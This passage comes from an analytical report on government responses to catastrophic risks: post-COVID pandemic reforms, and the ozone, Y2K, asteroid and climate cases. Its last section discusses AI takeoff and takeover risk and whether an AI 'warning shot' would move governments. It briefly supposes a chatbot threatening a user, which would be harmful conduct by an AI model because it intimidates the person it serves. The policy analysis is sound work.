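FEMA does not appear to have published the planning annexes or the results of an exercise. Some emergency plans are confidential, so this is weaker evidence of inaction than a missed public deadline would be. Still, a secret plan would do little to reassure the state and local officials who would have to carry out much of it. If the annexes do not exist, the pattern matches what British auditors found after the Cygnus exercise, when officials identified what was missing and then completed about a third of the work. A department can pay a contractor for an assessment without changing anything it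 does, whereas a plan for feeding people after a nuclear war would oblige many agencies to find staff, supplies and money.

### What governments built

Other promises fared better. In 2024, the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the only one it had in January 2020. This may help, but the new alert does not oblige governments to act, and most did little for a month after the WHO issued the old one.

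In 2021 the G20 HLIP, an expert panel commissioned by the G20 group of large economies, proposed a Global Health Threats Fund of $10 billion a year. Governments instead created the Pandemic Fund in 2022, with the World Bank as host. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, totalled $885 million, less than a tenth of what the panel wanted each year. Poorer countries have used the money for laboratories, disease surveillance and staff, none of which they could count on before.

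Several institutions for spotting outbreaks date from the same period. In 2021 the WHO opened a centre for epidemic intelligence in Berlin and the European Union set up a health emergency authority. The US CDC also started a forecasting centre.

| Promise | Date | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted May 2025 | Not open for signature; annex due May 2027 | WHO |
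| Amended health regulations | Adopted 2024 | In force for most countries since September 2025; rejected by the US | Rebel News for the US position |
| Large international preparedness fund | Proposed 2021 | Pandemic Fund running since 2022, on a much smaller scale | G20 HLIP for the proposal |
| $30 billion for US preparedness | Requested March 2021 | Absent from the law of August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act |
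| Stricter US rules on risky research | Issued May 2024 | Funding suspended in May 2025; new policy missed its September 2025 deadline | Executive Order 14292 |
| Better US coronavirus vaccines | Announced 2023 | 22 mRNA projects wound down from August 2025 | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Continued US membership of the WHO | Notice of withdrawal retracted January 2021 | Membership ended January 2026 | Rebel News for the 2026 withdrawal |
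| US plans for global catastrophes | Required December 2022 | Assessment published October 2024; no annexes apparently published | RAND for the assessment |

The promises that survived best created something new and required little sacrifice from existing institutions. The Berlin centre, for example, did not threaten anyone's budget or patents. Governments shrank, or are still negotiating, the promises that needed large sums every year or required one country to hand something valuable to another. The American reversals also resulted from a change of government, which would have mattered less if the measures had been backed by laws with protected funding.

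A longer table might look different, because this one lists prominent promises and people tend to hear about those that ran into trouble. No one has tallied the thousands of smaller changes, such as a hospital's new ventilation or a ministry's revised list of suppliers.

### Outbreaks as tests

New outbreaks also test the reforms, because a better system should detect and contain them faster. In spring 2026, hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, broke out on a cruise ship that docked in South Africa. Some passengers were very ill and a few people died. According to Daily Maverick, South African hospitals admitted patients from the ship, scientists began sequencing the virus immediately, and officials sent data to the WHO and helped trace contacts abroad.

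The article argues for South Africa's position in the treaty talks, and its praise for the country's conduct supports that argument. But if its account is right, South Africa responded well. The response can be used on both sides of the debate about the annex. South Africa shared its data quickly with no contract in place, which suggests that fast sharing does not depend on one. South African negotiators could reply that their country has now done this twice, and that others should not count on a third time. A small outbreak among passengers whose names were on a list was also an easier test than a virus spreading unnoticed through a city would be.

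It is harder to judge whether the response to Ebola has improved. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reported that in May 2026 the WHO was struggling to organise a response to a new outbreak while its members failed to agree on the annex. In September, before leaders met at the United Nations to discuss pandemics, two health security strategists called the disease the meeting's "real test" in Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026). Ebola could still be a pressing concern even if the response had not got worse, because war, distance and distrust can prolong an outbreak however well the WHO performs, and the licensed Ebola vaccine protects against only one of the viruses that cause the disease. A fair assessment would compare the days from first infection to detection, and from detection to vaccination, with those in earlier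 outbreaks of the same virus in similar places.

Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, became an international emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. Mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, according to the GPMB figures in Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*. They took longer even though wealthy countries already held stocks of a vaccine that worked against mpox, while scientists had to invent a COVID-19 vaccine first. The obstacles for mpox were money, regulation and willingness to share. This is the clearest sign that at least one part of the global response has deteriorated since the pandemic. The unfinished annex is supposed to fix that part.

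### The monitoring board's last report

The mpox figures come from the board's report of May 2026, *A World on the Edge*. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that, after a decade of investment, "the world is not safer from pandemics". New initiatives have improved parts of preparedness, but the board thinks that political division, damage to ecosystems and more travel have cancelled out the gains. Development assistance has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. Business Standard adds that health emergency funding rose during COVID-19 and then declined, as the old theory of panic and neglect would predict, so the theory fits aid budgets better than it fits American policy.

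Some of the board's evidence is ambiguous. The WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, which could mean that outbreaks are more common, that surveillance has improved, or both. Better surveillance would make the increase partly good news. The claim that risk has outpaced investment also depends on how one weighs dozens of indicators, and the board may lean towards a more pessimistic reading because its job is to warn.

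Governments do not dispute the conclusion, however. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a July draft of the declaration for September's UN meeting, described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". At the meeting, leaders renewed their commitment to prevention and called for more sustained investment, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). A few days earlier, Cullinan (2026) had observed in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that many leaders seemed to have little desire to do the work.

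The board, whose mandate ends in 2026, has asked governments to replace it with a permanent, independent monitor of pandemic risk. Without one, nobody will have the specific job of checking whether governments act on the latest declaration.

### A standing office for extreme risks

Before the pandemic, New Zealand officials had planned only for influenza and had not considered the border closure that later worked. Boyd and Wilson (2021) start from this experience in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* and identify seven obstacles to governing extreme risks. Governments fail to look far enough ahead, compare risks or coordinate across departments. Politics distorts decisions, secrecy protects them from criticism, institutions adapt too slowly, and nobody is accountable for a danger that crosses departmental lines.

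They then compare eight bodies that could do the work. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power, but ministers could use it for political ends, and the national risk register it keeps is secret. A ministry for the future would gather expertise but answer to a minister. The auditor-general is independent, but extreme risks would be one of many duties. The government's chief science adviser once published a series on risk, but it stopped when his term ended and the government changed.

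Boyd and Wilson prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a committee of MPs. The commissioner would answer to Parliament instead of ministers, have guaranteed funding, and report in public at fixed intervals. They see publication as a commitment device because a government that has openly admitted a risk must either deal with it or defend its decision not to.

In the American act, by contrast, Congress gave the job to a department that also runs border security and disaster relief. Boyd and Wilson argue that daily business will always crowd out rare dangers in such a department, and the late assessment and missing annexes are consistent with their argument. A commissioner responsible only for these risks might at least have told the public that a deadline had passed.

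It is less certain that anyone would have listened to such a commissioner. Boyd and Wilson concede that governments sometimes ignore New Zealand's existing commissioner for the environment. The GPMB is the closest global equivalent to their proposal, with independent members, public reports and a single subject. It warned about panic and neglect before COVID-19. During the pandemic, its *The window of opportunity for ending this pandemic and preventing the next* (2021) described reform as fragmented. Its final report finds the world no safer. The board could not summon ministers or require governments to answer, but a parliament can give its own officer those powers. The board's record suggests that a commissioner would need them, because publishing warnings was not enough.

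## Comparison of cases: threats on which governments acted, and climate change

Governments have acted on some of the dangers that experts warned them about. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, helped to fix a worldwide computer fault before 1 January 2000, and paid astronomers to find almost all of the largest asteroids that could hit the Earth. They have recognised climate change as a danger for more than three decades, yet global emissions are still close to their highest level. Comparing these cases may suggest what makes governments more likely to act, though four cases can't support firm conclusions.

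### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential products. Sunstein thinks people responded so readily because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans caused little hardship.

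No treaty limited CFCs for another nine years. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". European governments were even more doubtful, especially that of Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries was a large producer. Then a 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. By 1986, American companies had made progress on substitutes, and DuPont began to support international limits. It probably saw a chance to sell the substitutes where its competitors could no longer sell CFCs.

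The Reagan administration was divided over how far to go until its economists concluded that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs. The EPA estimated that a treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, largely by preventing millions of deaths from skin cancer by 2165. If the country made the same cuts alone, it would still gain $1,373 billion, or about $65 for every dollar it spent. The United States therefore had no reason to leave the work to others, unlike the students in Magdeburg who faced an uncertain threshold. The EPA's figures depend on guesses about the next 180 years, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold.

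In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. Developing countries got an extra ten years and financial help, which Sunstein puts at $400 million initially, and trade sanctions gave countries a reason to comply. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that substitutes made the problem cheap enough to solve that rich countries could pay poorer ones not to start producing CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to eliminate several of the chemicals.

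Governments have phased out nearly 99% of the substances banned under the Montreal Protocol, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. But the treaty exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected that use to decline. Instead, that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and a study reported by Down To Earth found that this could delay recovery by about seven years.

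Some writers doubt that cost-benefit analysis produced the treaty (for example, in a 2012 guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog). The timing partly supports them, since the American ban on propellants came nine years before the analysis that settled the argument in the White House. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, objects more broadly that nationwide totals of costs and benefits are a poor guide to political action. It may have mattered more that the costs fell on a few companies and that the largest of them found a way to profit from the treaty.

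### The Year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, many early programmers stored years as two digits, so their software would treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little for two decades. The fault began to cause problems in the 1990s, for example when shop terminals rejected credit cards that expired in "00".

In 1996, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began publishing grades for federal agencies' progress in fixing the year 2000 computer problem. Securities regulators told listed companies to disclose how ready they were. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work, although each organisation remained responsible for its own computers. The Commerce Department estimated the total American cost at about $100 billion, or roughly $365 per person. The federal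 government spent more than $8 billion of this, and private companies paid most of the rest. Estimates for the whole world started at about $300 billion, but they are rough, partly because many organisations replaced old equipment at the same time.

The year 2000 computer problem caused few serious failures. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and the Pentagon temporarily lost data from some of its spy satellites. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax. Italy and several other countries had spent far less than the United States and also escaped serious trouble.

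The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. He added that few people had an incentive to say so, because managers would be blamed for failures if they had advised against spending, but not for spending too much. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for American customers. Both sides are probably partly right. The fault was real, and leaving it in banking or air traffic systems would have been reckless, but Italy's uneventful New Year suggests that much of the work on minor systems could have waited.

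In Gailmard and Patty's model of elections, politicians who spend on prevention attract suspicion. Quiggin describes the reverse incentives for the Y2K computer fault, where people who didn't spend risked their careers because everyone knew the date on which their decision would come to light.

### Asteroids

In 1980, scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Under pressure from Congress, NASA committed in 1998 to finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. It met this goal a few years late.

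In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but gave it little extra money. NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search in 2009, and the budget had risen to about $40 million by 2014. The increase began before February 2013, when an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. By the 2020 deadline, NASA had found fewer than half of the asteroids. A space telescope that should find most of the rest will cost more than $1 billion, and NASA has been aiming to launch it in 2027.

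NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022, its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A change of 73 seconds would have counted as a success. The mission cost about $325 million. American taxpayers have paid for most of this work, although the whole world benefits.

A real threat soon tested the warning system. In December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025, the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, and an international network of observatories issued a formal notice. The chance reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

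When astronomers track an asteroid that will miss the Earth, the estimated chance of a hit normally rises and then suddenly falls. Suppose early observations show only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 800,000 kilometres long. The Earth covers about 13,000 kilometres of that line, so the chance of a hit is 1.6%. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

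The alert showed that astronomers could detect a threat and tell governments quickly. But the danger disappeared before anyone had to decide whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to counter a 3% risk, or which country should pay.

### Three decades of climate policy

The United Nations General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind" in 1988, and more than 180 countries signed a convention on it in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. According to Sunstein, prominent analyses at the time suggested that the protocol would cost Americans far more than it would gain them, although other economists thought these analyses understated the benefits. Daniel Magraw, commenting on the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that comparing Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol on ozone downplays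 important differences between ozone depletion and climate change.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the emissions gap, which is the difference between the emissions that countries' pledges would produce and those that would meet these goals. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that decades of insufficient action had made warming of more than 1.6°C unavoidable, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reported. Bringing temperatures back to 1.5°C by 2100 would now require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges would reduce them by 11–15% if carried out in full.

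The size of the emissions gap depends heavily on the benchmark, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that governments did more. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's summary, gives a gap for 2035 equivalent to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with total emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the previous year's benchmark, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020 and allowed almost no overshoot. The gap between pledges and current policies also appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

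Governments have made some progress on climate change. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations found that policies on electricity generation had cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with what they would otherwise have been. Carbon taxes and trading schemes cut them by 5–13%. Solar capacity has grown seven times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, but another 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

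The outlook for temperatures has improved less steadily. In 2024, UNEP projected 2.6–2.8°C of warming this century if countries kept their pledges, and in 2025 it lowered this to 2.3–2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). In 2026, the projection rose again to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Under current policies alone, warming could reach 2.8°C.

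The ozone treaty has also helped the climate. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase them down. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Five features side by side

Five features could plausibly explain why governments dealt with the first three threats more successfully than with climate change.

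| Feature | Ozone layer | Year 2000 fault | Asteroids | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | None in nature; the treaty set dates | 1 January 2000 | Only once a particular asteroid is on course | None in nature; missing agreed dates costs little |
| Affordable remedy | Yes, once there were substitutes | Yes, though expensive | Yes for the search; uncertain for deflection | Increasingly for electricity, less so elsewhere |
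| Who bears the cost | A few chemical companies, then their customers | Every organisation with old software | Mainly US taxpayers, at very little each | Fossil fuel producers heavily, nearly everyone somewhat |
| One responsible agency | EPA in the US, none worldwide | Coordinators, but each owner did the repairs | NASA in the US | None |
| Identifiable victims | Partly: people at risk of skin cancer | Mostly: each organisation and its customers | None until astronomers can predict an impact site | Many, but often poor, abroad or not yet born |

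A fixed deadline helps to explain government action only on the computer fault. Deadlines that governments set for themselves are weaker, because missing them may have few consequences. Only 60 of the 193 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. NASA missed its 2020 deadline even though Congress had set it in law.

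The explanation that governments act when a single agency is responsible fits the asteroid search best, but the work on the computer fault involved millions of separate owners. Identifiable victims cannot explain the asteroid search, because it began when nobody knew of any asteroid on course to hit Earth. The costs of the successes also fell differently, on a handful of companies in one case and on almost every large organisation in another.

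An affordable remedy is the only feature common to all three successes, though Americans paid thousands of times as much to fix their computers as they did each year to look for asteroids. The computer repairs were affordable because an organisation's own losses could easily have exceeded the bill. The EPA's estimates implied the same for the ozone treaty. The asteroid search cost so little that the United States could pay for it without much concern about who else benefited.

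A government that cuts carbon emissions faces a much worse trade-off. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming. If a country with 1% of the world's emissions stopped emitting for five years, it would therefore lower the peak by only about 0.001°C, and most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Legal Planet adds that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor, so they cannot pay rich countries to stop emitting.

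### How far four cases can be trusted

Five features that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations, so a feature may match the outcomes by luck. Suppose the features have nothing to do with success and each threat has an even chance of having each one. The chance that a particular feature is present in all three successes and absent from the failure is one in 16. The chance that at least one of the five fits that well is about 28%, and it rises if an analyst keeps adding features until one fits.

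Another problem is that a list of well-known threats will tend to include too many failures. People remember the ozone treaty as a triumph, but they forget many other successes or, as with the computer fault, come to doubt that there was ever a danger. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before an international campaign eradicated it by 1980, and few people now worry about it. A researcher who looks only for successes may instead include too few failures. The cases also differ in severity, since the computer fault and an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 would probably not have caused a global catastrophe even if nobody had acted.

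A remedy can also become affordable partly because some governments acted early. The US government's 1978 restrictions on CFCs gave American companies more reason to look for substitutes. Solar panels likewise became cheap partly because governments had subsidised them when they were expensive. A low final price therefore doesn't show that governments acted because the remedy was cheap.

Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by comparing more countries and more treaties. In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) rated countries by how badly a problem would harm them and how much reducing it would cost them. They then checked whether these ratings matched the countries' positions in negotiations on ozone and on acid rain in Europe. The ratings matched many of the positions, but not all. This supports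 the role of costs more strongly than the four cases do, because the countries in each negotiation faced the same threat at the same time.

*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), by Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and others, compares 14 sets of international rules, including those on whaling, oil pollution and the ozone layer. They found that conflicts of interest made success less likely, but that governments did better overall than the book's theory had predicted, and that capable institutions could partly make up for a difficult problem. The sample leaves out dangers on which governments never negotiated rules, so it probably makes cooperation look easier than it is.

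Pandemics also test this explanation. Preparing for them was affordable, since the Biden administration asked for only a tiny fraction of what Congress spent on relief. The UK also had a single lead department. Yet both countries neglected the work, so neither a cheap remedy nor a responsible agency is enough by itself. Action also depends on whether the people who could pay for protection will suffer if they don't. At the 3% annual likelihood in Matt Hancock's briefing, a health secretary who stays in office for two years has only about a 6% chance of facing an influenza pandemic, whereas a company director deciding in 1998 whether to fix the millennium bug could be certain that the year 2000 would arrive.

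Awareness accounts for much less of the difference between the cases. Scientists had warned governments about all of these threats, and opinion surveys find very large majorities who want more action on climate change, whereas few voters were demanding a search for asteroids. Some awareness was still necessary, since the ozone treaty would have been unlikely without the discoveries of 1974 and 1985, and public alarm about spray cans helped bring about the first American restrictions. But the American government also expected to gain from acting even if no other country did, and few governments have believed that about cutting carbon emissions. Cheaper solar and wind power may be changing that for electricity, because a country that replaces coal with them can get cleaner air and lower fuel bills whatever other countries do.

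## Arguments from the pandemic: would a warning move governments on a larger threat?

Before 2020, some people who study catastrophic risks thought that forecasters were too pessimistic about whether people would act to prevent disasters. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that we often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Year 2000 computer bug.

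Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, whereas a prediction has to allow for what people will probably do. For example, a disaster might have a 50% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act vigorously. If there is an 80% chance that they will act vigorously, the correct prediction is 18%, so a forecaster who says 50% has given an accurate warning but overestimated the risk nearly threefold.

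The UK's worst case for COVID-19, in which 80% of the population would catch the virus, was a warning of this kind. No English region came close to that share in 2020, so the worst case would have been far too high as a prediction for that year.

Readers of Schubert's post replied with disasters that people had wrongly expected someone to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and bankers before 2008 believed the authorities had tamed recessions. Schubert answered that his claim was only that people overestimate the risk of sleepwalking into disaster on average, and that other considerations might outweigh this one. Establishing that average would require a representative sample of past warnings, not just a list of famous false alarms.

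In April 2016 he added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, it is hard to observe, it seems less urgent than other concerns, conflict or free riding hinders action, or the problem is technically harder than people thought. COVID-19 met at least the first two in early 2020, when infections in Britain were doubling about every four days and a shortage of tests hid most of them. A believer in sleepwalk bias could therefore have expected a weak response in February followed by drastic measures in March. But a believer could also attribute almost any failure to one of the five conditions afterwards, so the theory is hard to refute.

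### What the first months of the pandemic did to this confidence

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a more pessimistic lesson during the first wave. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), she asked whether society would cope better if advanced AI arrived gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require average growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

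The hope was that a slow AI takeoff would let institutions learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna thought COVID-19 had offered the same three opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. They had learned from SARS, but those lessons did not carry over to a virus that spread through people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, and most did not. Some people were still calling the virus "overblown" in March. Governments had to act before there was a consensus, when urging action looked panicky and dismissing the danger looked prudent. She concluded that, unless institutions improved, it was unclear whether a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

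In a later comment, Krakovna was somewhat hopeful because she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This suggests that governments can improve with practice, at least on threats like those they have already faced. But her other examples show that speed is not enough. Canada and the UK imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading within their borders, although such bans were known to be ineffective by that stage.

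Most governments took about two months to act on the pandemic, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. One objection to comparing it with AI is that such a delay, though disastrous in an epidemic, would matter little if governments had years to respond. But a danger that develops over years may never produce the sense of crisis that made them act in March. The better comparison for a slow threat is the period before 2020, when governments had many years to prepare for a new coronavirus. They look worse in that comparison, since few could blame their poor preparation on a lack of time.

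### Soares's argument

In early 2021, Nate Soares advised fellow effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to do everything they could to make governments handle biological risks sensibly. He saw it as a rehearsal for AI. In 2022 he judged that the rehearsal had failed. His argument has four premises:

1. Governments would find it much easier to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous than to restrict AI.
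2. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was a very strong warning.
3. Governments still did almost nothing, although people tried hard to persuade them.
4. If governments cannot do the easier task after such a warning, they will not do the harder one after a warning about AI.

He concluded that a smaller AI disaster probably wouldn't prompt the action needed to prevent a larger one.

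Soares considered two objections to this conclusion. AI might require only modest help from governments, or people who understand the danger might hold more senior positions by the time it arrives. He had some sympathy for the second objection but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone who relies on it has to explain why sensible people would be so much more influential in 2041 than they were in 2021.

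### Whether pathogen research was the easier case

Soares is right that less money is at stake in risky pathogen research than in AI. Governments pay for much of the pathogen research themselves and only a small number of scientists want to do it, while companies expect enormous profits from AI. People discussing his argument suggested as a rule of thumb that governments can easily ban what nobody much wants, such as human cloning. Even nuclear weapons were easier to control in one respect, because they cost their owners money. AI may keep earning more as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows at what point it would become catastrophic. The students in Magdeburg contributed too little when they faced the same kind of uncertainty.

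But how hard AI is to restrict depends on what a government tries to do. By 2022 the United States was already limiting China's access to technology, and some senators wanted to break up large technology companies. Measures like these might be easier than a worldwide ban on a type of experiment. Advanced chips are also made in only a few places, which gives governments something to control.

The low stakes of pathogen research can also make governments less likely to act. A $600,000 grant to a virologist has few defenders, but it is too small to hold a minister's attention for long. Governments have more reason to attend to AI, despite its powerful defenders, because they regard it as a matter of national security. Soares's first premise is therefore convincing when applied to a global ban, but much less so when applied to government action in general.

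### What COVID-19 was a warning about

The pandemic was a clear warning about pandemics but a more ambiguous one about laboratories, because nobody has settled whether the virus escaped from one. The possibility alone could justify stricter rules. An official who put the probability of a laboratory escape at 10% would attribute an expected 2.2 million of the 22 million excess deaths to a laboratory accident. But a politician who preferred to leave the research alone could say that the link was unproven.

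According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an event is more likely to change minds if it comes early enough for people to react, is visceral, happens suddenly and is at least partly unexpected. COVID-19 was visceral, but the images of crowded hospitals made people think of ventilators, masks and vaccines rather than laboratory safety.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957, was a clearer signal. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that Americans already knew about Soviet advances in science but remained complacent until the satellite showed them what those advances meant. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled. But nobody could doubt who had launched Sputnik, and the remedy was to give scientists money, which they had little reason to oppose. Restricting AI would take something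 away from people, so it would probably meet more resistance.

Many possible warnings about AI would be more ambiguous than Sputnik. If a chatbot threatens a user, people may disagree about whether it shows a dangerous tendency or a bug that the company can quickly fix. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warnings have already failed because even experts could not agree about what was happening.

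Uncertainty about how the virus began weakens Soares's inference from the pandemic, because it means governments had no clear warning about laboratories to ignore. It does little to weaken his conclusion, since a warning about AI may be just as easy to explain away. The stronger evidence for his third premise, that governments did almost nothing, is that they neglected ordinary preparedness, which did not require knowing the virus's origin.

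### How much governments did, and who asked them

"Almost nothing" was a fair summary of American policy on risky research in 2022, but it no longer is. The government tightened its rules in 2024 and suspended funding for dangerous experiments in 2025, though it then missed the deadline for a lasting policy. Soares was judging governments less than two years after he had urged people to start. One participant in the discussion said that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major law, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, the power to negotiate drug prices. Soares could fairly reply that governments might not have that long after a warning about AI.

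Other participants asked what the "valiant effort" to persuade governments had consisted of, but received few specifics. One explanation for why the Biden administration's request for $30 billion for preparedness failed was that nobody had built enough public support for it. In October 2022, a group that campaigned for pandemic prevention said on its website that its operations were on hold.

If few people pushed governments to act, the pandemic provides little evidence about whether governments respond to pressure. It still provides evidence about whether they act unprompted after a disaster, as many citizens seem to expect. Soares combined these two questions when he treated the pandemic as a test of both governments and the people advising them.

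A participant based in the UK had the opposite experience and came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. *Changing British Minds* (2021) gives this view some support. In it, a blogger writes that Dominic Cummings, by then out of government, had credited one of the blogger's posts with influencing British COVID-19 policy. This astonished the blogger, who admits that in late February 2020 he knew of no better policy than to shut everything down, including travel, and take time to think.

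The story suggests that an outsider can reach a government during a crisis, when officials are short of ideas. But it relies on the account of one adviser who happened to read such blogs, and it doesn't show that the outsider's advice was good. It also concerns an emergency decision, whereas Soares wanted permanent restrictions on research. Both accounts could be accurate if governments are easy to influence for a few weeks and then hard to influence for the next ten years.

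### From one failure to the next

The most direct reply to Soares disputes his fourth premise. A government is a collection of agencies with different staff, powers and political leaders, so it can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Participants suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example. A country gains far more from a bomb than a scientist gains from a risky experiment, yet governments have limited the number of nuclear-armed states.

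Others objected that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and could put pressure on smaller allies. This explains the success, but it also supports the reply. How hard a task is for governments depends on which powerful states and companies want it done, so we can't rank tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assume that failing at one rules out success at anything harder. The participant who made the reply still suggested only perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI.

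Another critic thought that Soares had assumed governments act rationally and quickly, then declared them hopeless when they did not. In the critic's view, political scientists never expected that, and COVID-19 should not have changed expectations much, because people who had studied the incentives already knew that governments underspend on prevention. The critic preferred to ask whether a threat endangers the decision-makers personally, has a clear date and comes with a ready remedy, and cited the Year 2000 repairs and the asteroid search as cases where governments had acted.

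Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that this misread the argument. Soares did not expect perfect rationality from anyone, including companies. He thought AI was a harder problem than any government had ever solved. A plan that depended on governments therefore needed evidence that outsiders could get at least one of them to perform better than any had before. The pandemic was probably the best chance to find such evidence, and none appeared. Bensinger added that marginal improvements might still help, and that people should rely less on governments.

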